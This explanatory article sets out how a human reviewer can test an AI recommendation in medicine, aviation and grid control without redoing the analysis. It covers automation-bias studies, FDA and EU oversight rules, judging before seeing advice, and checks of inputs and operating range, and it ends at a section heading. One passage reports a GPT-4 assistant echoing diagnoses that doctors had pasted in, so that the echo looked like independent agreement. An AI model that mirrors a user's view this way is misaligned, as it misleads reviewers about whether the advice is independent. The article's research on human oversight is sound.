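# How a human operator can challenge an AI recommendation in a safety-critical decision without redoing the analysis

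## What it means to challenge an answer one cannot reproduce

In medicine, aviation and engineering, AI systems increasingly make recommendations, which are actions or conclusions that a person must accept, delay or reject. The person's approval serves as a safeguard on the assumption that they would notice a wrong recommendation. That assumption is weakest where the person could not have worked out the answer alone, which is often the reason for using the system.

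A medical physicist in a hospital's radiotherapy department must sign each treatment plan before the patient receives any radiation. The plan sets the directions from which the beams enter the body, the shape of each beam and how much radiation it delivers, so that the tumour gets the prescribed dose and the organs around it get as little as possible. In this example, an AI system has produced the plan from a CT scan in a few minutes. The physicist could build her own plan with conventional software, but that would take hours, and she has perhaps thirty minutes. She has never seen the past plans the system learned from. She also cannot follow how the system got from the scan to the machine settings, because it used a very large number of numerical weights that mean nothing to her individually and not much more to the people who built it.

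Even if she made her own plan, a difference between it and the system's would not by itself show that either was wrong, because two competent planners will often produce different but acceptable plans for the same patient. She needs to know whether this plan is safe for this patient, and she can find out a good deal about that without making a plan of her own. Re-derivation means working out the answer again from the original data by a full analysis. A check is any test of a recommendation that takes much less work than re-derivation. Challenging a recommendation that one cannot reproduce means relying on checks and being ready to withhold approval because of them.

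### Four obstacles

An operator may be unable to reproduce an AI recommendation because they lack the time, data or skill, or because the method is opaque. The reason matters because a check that works in one of these cases may be useless in another.

Shortage of time is the mildest reason an operator cannot reproduce an answer. The physicist could make a plan herself if she had a free afternoon, so she can examine any small part of the system's plan as deeply as she likes. She can also write down limits and typical values in advance, which then take almost no time to consult. And she can often postpone the treatment by a day, an option that a pilot on final approach does not have.

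Some reviewers cannot reproduce an answer because they lack the data. Suppose a grid controller receives a recommendation to disconnect a power line, and the system computed it from thousands of sensor readings that the controller's screen does not display. The controller could not repeat the calculation even with unlimited time, and would not notice a faulty reading among the inputs. But the controller can still get evidence from elsewhere, for example by calling the substation, and can ask which inputs the system used and whether any were missing.

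A reviewer may also lack the expertise to reproduce an answer. A family doctor who receives a recommendation about a rare cancer may have the complete record and unlimited time and still be unable to do an oncologist's reasoning. The doctor can still make checks that need less expertise, such as whether the record belongs to the right patient, whether the proposed drug is on the patient's allergy list, and whether the guideline the system cites contains the advice. The doctor can also ask an oncologist. But a reviewer who lacks expertise may misread the result of a check as easily as the recommendation itself, which somewhat weakens every check the reviewer has to interpret.

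When a method is opaque, the reviewer cannot inspect its steps, even with every input and the finished output in hand. The reviewer can still test the output and, if it is possible to change an input slightly, see how the recommendation changes. For the physicist, opacity is perhaps less serious than it sounds, because a plan is a list of machine settings, and the dose they would deliver follows from physics, however the system chose them. Opacity is much more serious when the whole output is the phrase "high risk", which gives the reviewer almost nothing to test.

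### Scoring a review

A reviewer can fail by passing a wrong recommendation or by flagging a correct one. Suppose a department reviews 100 recommendations, and a panel of experts later establishes that ten were wrong.

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is wrong | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Recommendation is correct | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

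The catch rate, or sensitivity, is the share of wrong recommendations that a check or reviewer flags, here 6 of 10, or 60%. The false-alarm rate, which equals one minus the specificity, is the share of correct recommendations that it flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%.

The catch rate and the false-alarm rate have to be read together, because a reviewer can reach a catch rate of 100% by flagging everything, or a false-alarm rate of zero by signing everything. The overall share of right calls is no better as a guide. The reviewer in the table makes the right call 87 times in 100 (6 plus 81). A colleague who signed everything without reading it would be right 90 times, but would let through ten wrong recommendations instead of the reviewer's four. Nine of the reviewer's fifteen flags are false alarms, so a flag at these rates is a reason to look further but is far from proof that the system has erred.

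Nobody can fill in this table during ordinary work. The department sees 15 flags and 85 approvals, and it learns of the four misses, if at all, when something goes wrong. Someone has to measure the catch rate deliberately, using cases whose correct answers are already known.

Any such measurement holds only for the kinds of error it included. Comparing the dose with a fixed limit may catch nearly every tenfold error but almost none of the cases where the tumour outline is a centimetre out of place. The AI system's record is similarly limited to its operating range, which is the kinds of cases and data for which its makers or users have shown it to work. If they tested a planning system only on adults with prostate cancer, a child with a spinal tumour is outside that range, and a good record with the adults gives the physicist very little reason to trust the child's plan.

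### Why checking can be cheaper than solving

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, because the checker tests one candidate instead of searching through many. Most people would need many trial divisions to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but only one multiplication to confirm that 83 and 97 work. Radiotherapy planning is partly similar. The planning system has to find a good combination among an enormous number of possible beam settings. The physicist can check the proposed combination by having separate software calculate the resulting dose, then comparing that dose with the prescription and the limits for each organ.

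Even when the question is the same, one answer can be harder to check than another. If a system marks a spot on a scan as a tumour, a radiologist can look at the spot. If it reports that the scan contains no tumour, the radiologist has nowhere in particular to look, and the direct test is to read the whole scan, which is the original task. The exact wording of the claim matters as well. A physicist can test "This plan keeps the spinal cord below its limit" with one calculation, but would need some knowledge of all the other plans to assess "This is the best plan for this patient".

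A quick check usually tests a condition that any correct recommendation must meet, but some wrong recommendations meet it too. If the calculated dose to the spinal cord exceeds the limit, either the plan or the check is wrong, and the physicist has grounds to stop even if she has no idea what a good plan would look like. If the dose is below the limit, she has ruled out only the errors that would have pushed it above. A plan aimed at the wrong lump can still keep the dose to every organ within its limit. A reviewer may therefore be justified in refusing a recommendation well before she would be justified in an override, which means replacing the recommendation with her own choice.

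### What the law requires

American and European rules on human review require much less of the reviewer than redoing the analysis, but they differ on what the reviewer must be able to do.

In the United States, the issue arises in deciding which software counts as a medical device. Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, on four conditions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets them in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026. Under the last condition, Criterion 4, the developer must intend the software to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, and so rely primarily on their own judgement. The FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the inputs it needs, including their required quality. Developers should also describe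 in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, with enough about the data for a clinician to judge whether the people in it resemble the patient. The output should include relevant facts about the individual patient and point out gaps, such as a missing or corrupted input value. The agency also warns against information overload and recommends putting the details that matter most to the decision first.

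The guidance includes a worked example of a product that fails Criterion 4. The software reads a patient's medical record, including the latest mammography report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The decision is not urgent, and the clinician has the time and training to assess the underlying studies. FDA still concludes that the product fails, because the clinician cannot tell which information from the record the software used, whether the developer kept the validation data independent of the development data, or which variables influenced the recommendation most.

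Disclosure can fix that sort of failure, but not a lack of time. The FDA holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet Criterion 4, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. Its reasoning rests partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. This bias leads people to follow incorrect advice, or to fail to act because the software did not prompt them, and the FDA holds that it grows when a situation is urgent. Software that raises an alarm for stroke or sepsis therefore remains a regulated device, however much its developer discloses.

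Criterion 4 is a condition for exemption from device regulation. It imposes no duty on clinicians, and the guidance is nonbinding. The physicist's software does not qualify for the exemption. It creates an individual radiotherapy plan from a patient's images, and the FDA classes such software as a device because it analyses medical images and produces a specific treatment directive. Its maker must satisfy the rules for devices, but Criterion 4 does not oblige the maker to show the physicist the basis of each plan. Another weakness is that the criterion concerns what developers intend and supply, so a product could meet it even if its users caught few errors. The FDA mentions usability testing only as something developers may need in some cases.

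The European Union's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of this requirement. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output and bring the system to a safe halt. The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it, although EU or national law may waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control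 and asylum.

Most of Article 14 concerns whether a person understands the system as a whole and is free to refuse it, while the American criterion concerns the basis for a single recommendation. A physicist who knew the planning system's general weaknesses and had a working override would have much of what the article lists, but she might still be unable to tell whether today's plan was bad. The article also requires that she be able to interpret the output correctly. This helps, but how much depends on the tools the provider supplies.

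None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set new dates but did not change the wording of Article 14. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components in the supply of electricity. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, and this later date would ordinarily cover the physicist's planning system. If the system is already on the market by then, Article 14 will apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

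The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful human involvement. The finding is from *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, as quoted in *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026). Tom Crick is chief scientific adviser at the UK's culture department but was writing in a personal capacity. The committee was discussing automated decisions on people's rights and entitlements, so its finding applies to radiotherapy only by analogy. The finding is also advice to the government, which had two months to respond. The deadline passed without any commitments, according to *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, an account by the campaign group Privacy International of its part in the inquiry.

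Earlier research supports the committee's doubt. Crick cites a 2022 review by Green of 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Green argued that such policies often assume people can perform oversight that, on the evidence, they cannot perform reliably, and that the policies may lend false reassurance about flawed systems. Crick adds that a reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on a judgement within the time available. The committee demands that the reviewer be informed and independent enough to form that judgement objectively, rather than simply letting the system's output shape it.

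## Forming a view before seeing the recommendation

A reviewer first decides whether to look at the recommendation straight away or write down their own judgement beforehand. The physicist, for example, can take two minutes to note what she expects a plan for this patient to look like before she opens the AI system's plan. If she opens it first, anything she writes afterwards will be partly a response to it.

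A reviewer who sees the recommendation first may anchor on it, starting from that answer and usually adjusting too little. The reviewer may also cut short the search for evidence, because the recommendation draws attention to some places and away from others. Writing down a view first should reduce anchoring, but it will protect the search only if the reviewer looks through the evidence before writing.

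### How wrong advice does its damage

In the 2023 study *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists wrongly believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

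| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. These figures compare right advice with wrong advice and include no readings made without advice, so they do not show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged anyway. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no real consequences. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead specialists, but it does not reliably show how often this happens in a clinic.

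*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) is an eye-tracking study with an unassisted baseline. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with a commercial system that marked suspicious regions. On the 14 cancers that the system had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Their rate of gaze fixations on those images fell by about 6%, from 0.47 to 0.44 a second, which seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half their sensitivity. Presumably some readers looked at the cancer but dismissed it because the system had not marked it.

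False marks did less harm. On the 14 cases where the system had marked something harmless, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The researchers concluded that vendors should concentrate on reducing missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false marks on their own, according to AuntMinnie's trade news report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The study was small and its test set was deliberately full of errors, but the results fit the earlier point that an all-clear is harder to check than a mark.

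Radiologists can search less of an image and still read it better. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues studied 12 screening radiologists reading 150 examinations, half of them with cancer. With AI support, the radiologists looked directly at 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, spent longer on the lesions, and were better overall at telling cancers from healthy breasts. A system that is usually right saves its users from searching where there is nothing to find, but the harm from searching less falls on the patients whose cancer the system missed.

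A recommendation can even determine what evidence an operator's decisions produce. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (*PLOS Digital Health*, July 2026), Vinas, Blanco and Matute gave 105 doctors a series of 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled 30 of them highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 hardly sensitive. For each patient, the doctor chose whether to give the drug, then saw whether the patient recovered. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the labels were worthless and the drug's true effectiveness was 50 on the 0-to-100 scale that the doctors used at the end. The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 69.5 and 51 respectively. In a second experiment, with 118 doctors, 70% of patients recovered whether they took the drug or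 not, so the correct rating was zero. The doctors' average ratings for the two groups were 67.6 and 47.2.

To find this out, a doctor had to withhold the drug from a fair number of patients with each label and compare the results. Following the labels made this comparison difficult. In the first experiment, the average doctor left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show what happens without the drug. Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the label may have been sensible, since the doctors knew nothing about the disease. An operator who cannot reproduce an analysis is in a similar position, though a real clinician would have more information. The doctors always saw the label first, so the experiments don't show whether forming a judgement before seeing it would have helped.

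### Trials in which judging first helped

Cognitive forcing measures interrupt a quick decision and push the person to think it through. Examples are a checklist, a delay or a rule that the person must answer before seeing any advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested such measures on 199 members of the public, who had to identify the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a photograph of a meal. A simulated AI system identified it correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to ask for the suggestion.

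When the system was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once chose correctly 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people given cognitive forcing and 49% for people with no AI. Forcing therefore recovered a bit less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Across all the questions, including those where the system was right, forcing made no significant difference (57% against 56%). The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so there is no evidence here that judging first works better than a compulsory wait. Participants also tended to give the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best, so staff may be reluctant to adopt them.

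Many real systems allow no independent judgement. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes RisCanvi, which Catalan prisons use to predict whether inmates will reoffend. The system gives its assessment, and an official then confirms or changes it. The paper cites one count in which officials disagreed with the system 3.2% of the time. In two experiments on this kind of arrangement, participants judged defendants' guilt from witness statements, with help from a supposed AI system that was sometimes wrong. The wrong assessments reduced accuracy most when people saw them before making their own judgement.

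*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence for judging first. Trainee teachers at a Chinese university read 12 descriptions of classroom situations and chose both a teaching plan and the reason for it. Half the AI recommendations matched the answer of an expert panel, and half contained a plausible error. When the recommendation was misleading, trainees who had recorded their own choice beforehand got both parts right 53.5% of the time, against 37.3% for those who saw the recommendation first. They copied the bad advice in full 25.8% of the time, against 46.8% for the other group. With good advice, the two groups scored 65.2% and 66.2%, a difference that could easily be chance.

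Yan's trial also included a group that worked without AI. Trainees who judged first and then saw misleading advice did about as well as that group, which is the most one could reasonably expect. Trainees who saw the misleading advice first did worse. The participants were students answering multiple-choice questions, and the trial was too small to rule out that judging first leads to slightly worse performance when the advice is good.

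### A system that fails while people are using it

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) expected a similar benefit but did not find it. They call their 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The rest were 19 residents and 11 more experienced doctors. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten, with help from an AI system. Participants were told beforehand that the system had been 96% accurate in validation.

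The researchers had edited the system's answers by hand so that the system was right 90% of the time in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and never in the last. In the last block they also paired the sound of one recording with the visual trace of another, as a further sign that something had broken. Half the participants saw the recommendation before listening. The other half listened, answered and rated their confidence, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

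Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and the questions were yes-or-no, so participants answered correctly only when they rejected the recommendation. They therefore rejected 58% of the wrong recommendations, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The judge-first group did worse than the others, at 52% against 65%.

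That group's initial judgments of the heart sounds stayed about as accurate through all four blocks, but after seeing the recommendations they changed more correct answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to correct ones. Their confidence in their initial answers also fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the system did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people who kept disagreeing with the system to doubt themselves rather than the system. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did when asked directly whether anything about it had changed.

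Schlicker and colleagues offer two standards for successful oversight. One requires the person and the system together to beat the AI alone, while the other requires only that they not fall below the person's unassisted baseline. In the first block of ten sounds, participants scored 81% and the system scored 90%, so the system would have done better without them. In the other three blocks, participants beat the failing system but fell below their unassisted baseline. A hospital needs to know which failure it has because the remedies are opposite.

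The 12.5-point gap between the groups in the last block is weak evidence that judging first does harm. Each group had 24 people and scores varied widely, and the published standard deviations imply a standard error of about 7 points. All participants met the blocks in the same order, so fatigue or practice may have affected the results, and nobody can separate the effects of the last block's wrong answers and its mismatched sound and picture. Participants also had no patient present and very little other clinical information. A real malfunction would probably be subtler than a slide to zero, and a ward is busier than a quiet room with good headphones, so oversight in practice could well be worse.

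It is unclear why judging first helped Yan's trainees but not these participants. One possible reason is that the trainees had more to check the advice against. They had committed to a reason as well as an answer, and could reread the text to see that the advice did not account for part of it. A participant who had recorded "abnormal" and a confidence score had little basis for disputing a supposedly excellent system that disagreed.

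### What judging first costs

A view written first can become an anchor too. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and an AI system that was more accurate than they were. Those who recorded provisional findings before seeing the system's output rarely revised them. They agreed with the system less than those who saw its output first, whether it was right or wrong, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. This reluctance is worrying because a colleague's opinion would be most useful when the radiologist and the system disagree.

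When an AI system is strong, operators who stick to their first view can make worse decisions. In a 2026 trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 doctors work through written cases with an assistant built on GPT-4, a language model that newer ones have since overtaken. Doctors who saw the assistant's analysis first scored 85%. Those who judged first scored 75% before seeing any AI output and 82% afterwards. The 3-point difference between the groups' final scores was not significant, and the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. However, the AI-first doctors did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9%. The assistant alone averaged 87%, so these doctors had little to lose by relying on it. The trial provides very little evidence about whether they would have noticed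 if it had made a serious mistake.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the value of judging first depends on how often the system is wrong. Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *g* the accuracy gained on those by judging first, and *c* the accuracy lost on the correct ones. Average accuracy then changes by *pg* − (1 − *p*)*c*. In Yan's trial *g* was 16.2 points, *c* was 1.0 and half the recommendations were wrong, for a net gain of 7.6 points. With the same *g* and *c*, the gain would disappear if the system was wrong less than about 6% of the time. Yan's estimate of *c* is too uncertain to make that threshold reliable, but the formula shows why judging first can raise accuracy in a trial with many planted errors and lower it in a trial of a system that is rarely wrong. The formula also gives every error equal weight. Where accepting a wrong recommendation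 could kill someone and doubting a correct one causes a ten-minute delay, judging first can be worthwhile even if average accuracy does not improve.

### What to write down

Participants in all these comparisons of order could attempt the whole task unaided, but the physicist can't produce her own plan in thirty minutes, so she has to write down what she expects of the recommended plan instead. None of the trials tested a partial view of this kind, so the procedure below is only a reasonable extension of the evidence.

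1. Before opening the recommendation, the reviewer looks through the available evidence and writes down the expected answer, or a range for it. The physicist might note the prescribed dose, and that the tumour lies beside the spinal cord, so the cord should be the organ closest to its limit.
2. The reviewer adds the observation behind that expectation, and one finding that would justify refusing the recommendation.
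3. The reviewer notes how confident they are. "No view" is an acceptable entry. A guess made to fill the box may harden into an anchor, or pass for independent confirmation if it happens to match.
4. The note stays out of the AI system's input until the system has answered.
5. If the recommendation differs from the note, the reviewer goes back to the evidence or asks a colleague, and then records the decision and the reason for it.

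The fourth step matters especially with language models, because a model may repeat a view that the reviewer shares too early, and the repetition can look like agreement. Doctors in the judge-first arm of the trial by Everett and colleagues pasted their own answers into the assistant along with the case. In a sample of those cases, the assistant's list, which was supposed to be independent, contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen the doctor's answers.

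Three or four lines are enough to record a view before seeing the recommendation. Fogliato and colleagues found that recording provisional findings added no time overall, and in the trial by Everett and colleagues, judging first took about a minute longer on cases that lasted ten or eleven minutes. An operator who has only seconds cannot write anything for each case, so has to decide the expected values and grounds for refusal beforehand.

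### Uses of the record

Recording an operator's view before they see the recommendation makes it possible to measure whether the AI helped or harmed the decision, even where recording the view does not improve the decision itself. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a 2026 study, covers 1,300 assessments in which clinicians diagnosed ear images before and after seeing an AI system's answer. After AI support, clinicians corrected 384 initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to incorrect ones. They rejected the system's recommendation 104 times, and their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of those cases, which is useful for a department to know before it encourages overrides. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study, also compared answers before and after AI feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when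 the feedback was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was incorrect.

The record can also reveal a failing system that no individual has noticed. Suppose a doctor judges three in four heart sounds correctly without the system, and the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the system's. On a yes-or-no question, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. If the system is 90% accurate, that happens in 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 30% of cases. At 50% accuracy they disagree in half of cases, and at zero accuracy in 75%. A department that pooled these disagreements across its staff would see the rise without knowing the correct answers. Harder cases or weaker reviewers could also cause a rise, so it would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't prove that the system is failing. Sánchez proposes disagreement rates as a safety indicator but notes that the idea still needs testing in practice.

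Making a judgement first may also help operators keep the skill they need to review the recommendation. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists whose clinics adopted AI. In procedures done without AI, their detection rate for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, fell from 28.4% before the adoption to 22.4% after it. The study compared only the three months before with the three months after, so other changes could explain the fall. Schlicker and colleagues see preserving skill as a possible reason for independent judgement, even though it did not improve accuracy in their own experiment.

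## Checking the inputs, the system's range and the rough size of the answer

After writing down what she expects, the physicist opens the plan. She can test it in three steps without knowing how the system produced it.

1. She confirms that the system worked on the right case, with current and complete data.
2. She confirms that the case lies within the system's operating range.
3. She compares the answer with a rough estimate, a physical limit, a hard rule or similar past cases.

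The operator checks the inputs first because a wrong one can make the later comparisons worthless. If somebody typed the wrong prescription, a plan that delivers it perfectly will pass every test that assumes the prescription is right.

### Confirming the inputs

Operators who cannot repeat an analysis can often still read its inputs. For a radiotherapy plan, these include the patient's identity, the date of the scan, the side of the body, the prescription and any earlier radiation treatment. The physicist should compare each item with the original record, such as the doctor's signed prescription, and not with a second screen that copies the value from the same place. She should also look for blanks, because an empty field for earlier radiation may mean either that the patient had none or that nobody asked.

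Pilots' checks of take-off data often lack that link to an original record. *Use of Erroneous Parameters at Takeoff*, an article in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, summarises a French study which found that some checks confirm only that a pilot has entered a value, not that the value is accurate. Comparing one item across several documents can also fail, because a wrong number copied into all of them will still match.

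Old data can look just like current data. American forces used Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, in the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. If the press reports are right, someone might have found the error by asking how old the intelligence was, without redoing the targeting analysis.

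Much of this comparison is tedious, and software does it better than people. *Development and evaluation of an automated report‐based chart checking tool* (Semeniuk and Wroe, 2026) describes a conventional program that compares more than fifty items in a radiotherapy plan with the hospital's treatment records in about ten seconds. The program found at least one error in about 49% of 463 plans awaiting a physicist's review. Most of these errors were minor, and the most common was a mismatch between the positioning images the doctor had prescribed and those scheduled. In just over half of the prescription errors, staff had sent the plan for review before a doctor had approved the prescription.

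The program also found errors in 37% of 159 other plans that physicists had already approved. The two percentages come from different plans, so they can't show what share of errors the physicists catch, but the physicists were evidently passing many mismatches that a program can spot. The program does not check whether the planner used the correct scan, or whether the plan treats the intended target on the intended side. A physicist with thirty minutes should probably spend some of them on those two questions and leave matching numbers to software.

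### Why reviewers missed wrong margins

A wrong entry may be obvious on the form where someone typed it but very hard to see in the finished plan. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, using a prototype of the Radiation Planning Assistant. This AI-based system outlines the organs on a CT scan and creates the plan automatically, but a person must enter the prescription and the margin. The margin is a layer of tissue around the target that the beams must also cover, because organs move and patients never lie in exactly the same position twice. The protocol for the prostate patients in the study set a dose of 60 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation) and a margin of 4 mm at the back and 6 mm in all other directions.

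Five physicists, with three months to ten years of experience, each reviewed 20 plans. In five of the plans, the researchers had deliberately entered a prescription of 66 gray, a margin of 3 mm all round, or both. The physicists could refer to the protocol but not to the form that recorded the entries, because the researchers assumed many reviewers in a real clinic would not open it.

The physicists caught 80% of the wrong prescriptions and never flagged a correct one. Two of them did not comment on margins and missed every margin error. The other three caught every margin error but also wrongly flagged 14, 11 and 6 of the 16 plans with correct margins (specificities of 13%, 31% and 63%). A margin flag from the physicist who wrongly flagged 14 plans was therefore weak evidence of an error.

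The plans with wrong margins looked right because the standard test of a plan measures the dose inside the region that the margin defines. At least 98% of that region should receive 57 gray or more. In the plans with the 3 mm margin, the system drew too small a region but covered it well, so 98% of it typically received at least 59.0 gray. When the researchers redrew the region with the protocol's margin, the figure fell to 56.2 gray, which fails the test. A physicist who read "59.0" therefore had no reason to suspect that the margin had been mistyped unless she measured it.

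The margin is hard to measure. Two of the three physicists who checked margins used an on-screen ruler, which is difficult to do accurately on a small three-dimensional shape. One recreated the margin in the hospital's own planning software, but different programs draw slightly different margins from the same instruction, and Court and colleagues consider it reasonable to expect agreement to within 1 mm. The wrong margin differed from the right one by 1 mm at the back of the prostate, so a reviewer who allows for software differences will miss that part of the error. But treating every small difference there as an error would flag correct plans. The difference was 3 mm in the other directions and should have been easier to see.

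Extra cues didn't help. In half the plans, the researchers put "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin" in the region's name, but the reviewers seem to have paid little attention to it. The researchers later added a reference outline 5 mm from the target to some plans, and specificity did not improve.

The study was small, with five reviewers from one institution and only prostate plans, so the exact percentages mean little. Even so, two of the five trained reviewers skipped the check altogether, which is worrying. After discussing the results with the participants, the researchers proposed default margins for each hospital, a warning whenever someone changes a default, and software to verify the margin. They have not yet tested these measures. A simpler remedy, also untested, is to put the entry form next to the protocol. A reviewer who sees "3 mm" on one and "4 mm posterior, 6 mm all other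 directions" on the other can spot the mismatch without measuring the margin.

### Inputs that the user creates

Some inputs have no original record to compare them with. An ultrasound image depends on where the operator holds the probe, how hard they press and which frame they keep. In *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules*, Edström, Makouei and colleagues (2025) had 20 medical students and doctors scan the same five patients, each with a lump in the thyroid gland. The participants froze the image they thought showed the lump best, marked the area of interest, and ran an AI system called S-Detect, which labelled the lump as possibly benign or possibly malignant.

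The system's accuracy averaged 71%, but it ranged from 40% (two of the five patients labelled correctly) to 100%, depending on who did the scanning. Only one patient had cancer, and the system identified it in 15% of the scans. Experience made no significant difference. The system was right 72% of the time for the nine experienced doctors and 74% for the eight students.

Five patients are far too few to show how accurate the system would be in a clinic. But everyone scanned the same patients on the same set of machines, so the spread must have come from the images and the areas the participants marked. The trial does not show how much of the spread reflects lasting differences between people, because one person's images may also vary between attempts. The participants also did not reliably recognise bad output. After seeing the system's label, they changed their biopsy recommendation in 11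 cases, seven times for the worse and four for the better.

A reviewer who receives only the words "possibly benign" should ask for the image. Even a reviewer who cannot classify the lump can often see whether the image is blurred, whether it shows the whole lump, and whether someone marked the right lump.

### Confirming the operating range

Even with correct data, the system can give a bad recommendation if the case is unsuitable for it. To check the operating range, the reviewer needs a written description of the cases, equipment, task and software version that the makers or users tested. The reviewer compares today's case with each item. If the description does not mention an important feature of the case, it is safest to assume that nobody tested the system with that feature.

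A change of equipment that makes little difference to a person may make a large difference to an AI system. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Li and Wang, 2026) describes a test in which one system assessed images of the same 100 microscope slides of thyroid cells, taken with a laboratory scanner and with a smartphone. The system's AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, was 0.978 with the scanner and 0.895 with the smartphone. It therefore put about 2% of such pairs in the wrong order with the scanner and about 10% with the smartphone, though the size of the drop is uncertain with only 100 slides. When the developers added colour variations to the training images, the smartphone AUC rose to 0.960, so the system had probably depended on colours that the phone recorded differently.

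The way patients reach the clinic can also put them outside the range. Developers of thyroid systems often use patients who have had surgery, because the removed tissue gives a firm diagnosis. But surgeons mostly operate on lumps that already look suspicious, so a clinic that assesses every new lump sees many more harmless ones. Li and Wang warn against applying predictive values from surgical patients to a first assessment. If cancer is rarer among the clinic's patients, a larger share of the system's cancer warnings will be false, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

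A case can match the description on every obvious point and still be unusual. Suppose the physicist's system has a good record in adults with prostate cancer, and today's patient fits that description but has a metal hip. The metal distorts the CT scan, so the software may misjudge how much radiation the tissue around it absorbs. Reviewers in the study by Court and colleagues did notice a plan in which nobody had corrected for a hip prosthesis. Noticing such problems requires some knowledge of what can disturb the system's inputs, but much less knowledge than planning the treatment does.

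A recommendation for a case outside the system's range may still be right, but the reviewer needs better evidence from elsewhere before accepting it. Li and Wang recommend that designers build in tests of image quality and make the system decline to answer when it does not support an input. These safeguards will mostly work for problems that the designers foresaw. After a software update, the system's range is uncertain again, because a good record with the old version may not carry over.

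### A take-off with the wrong weight

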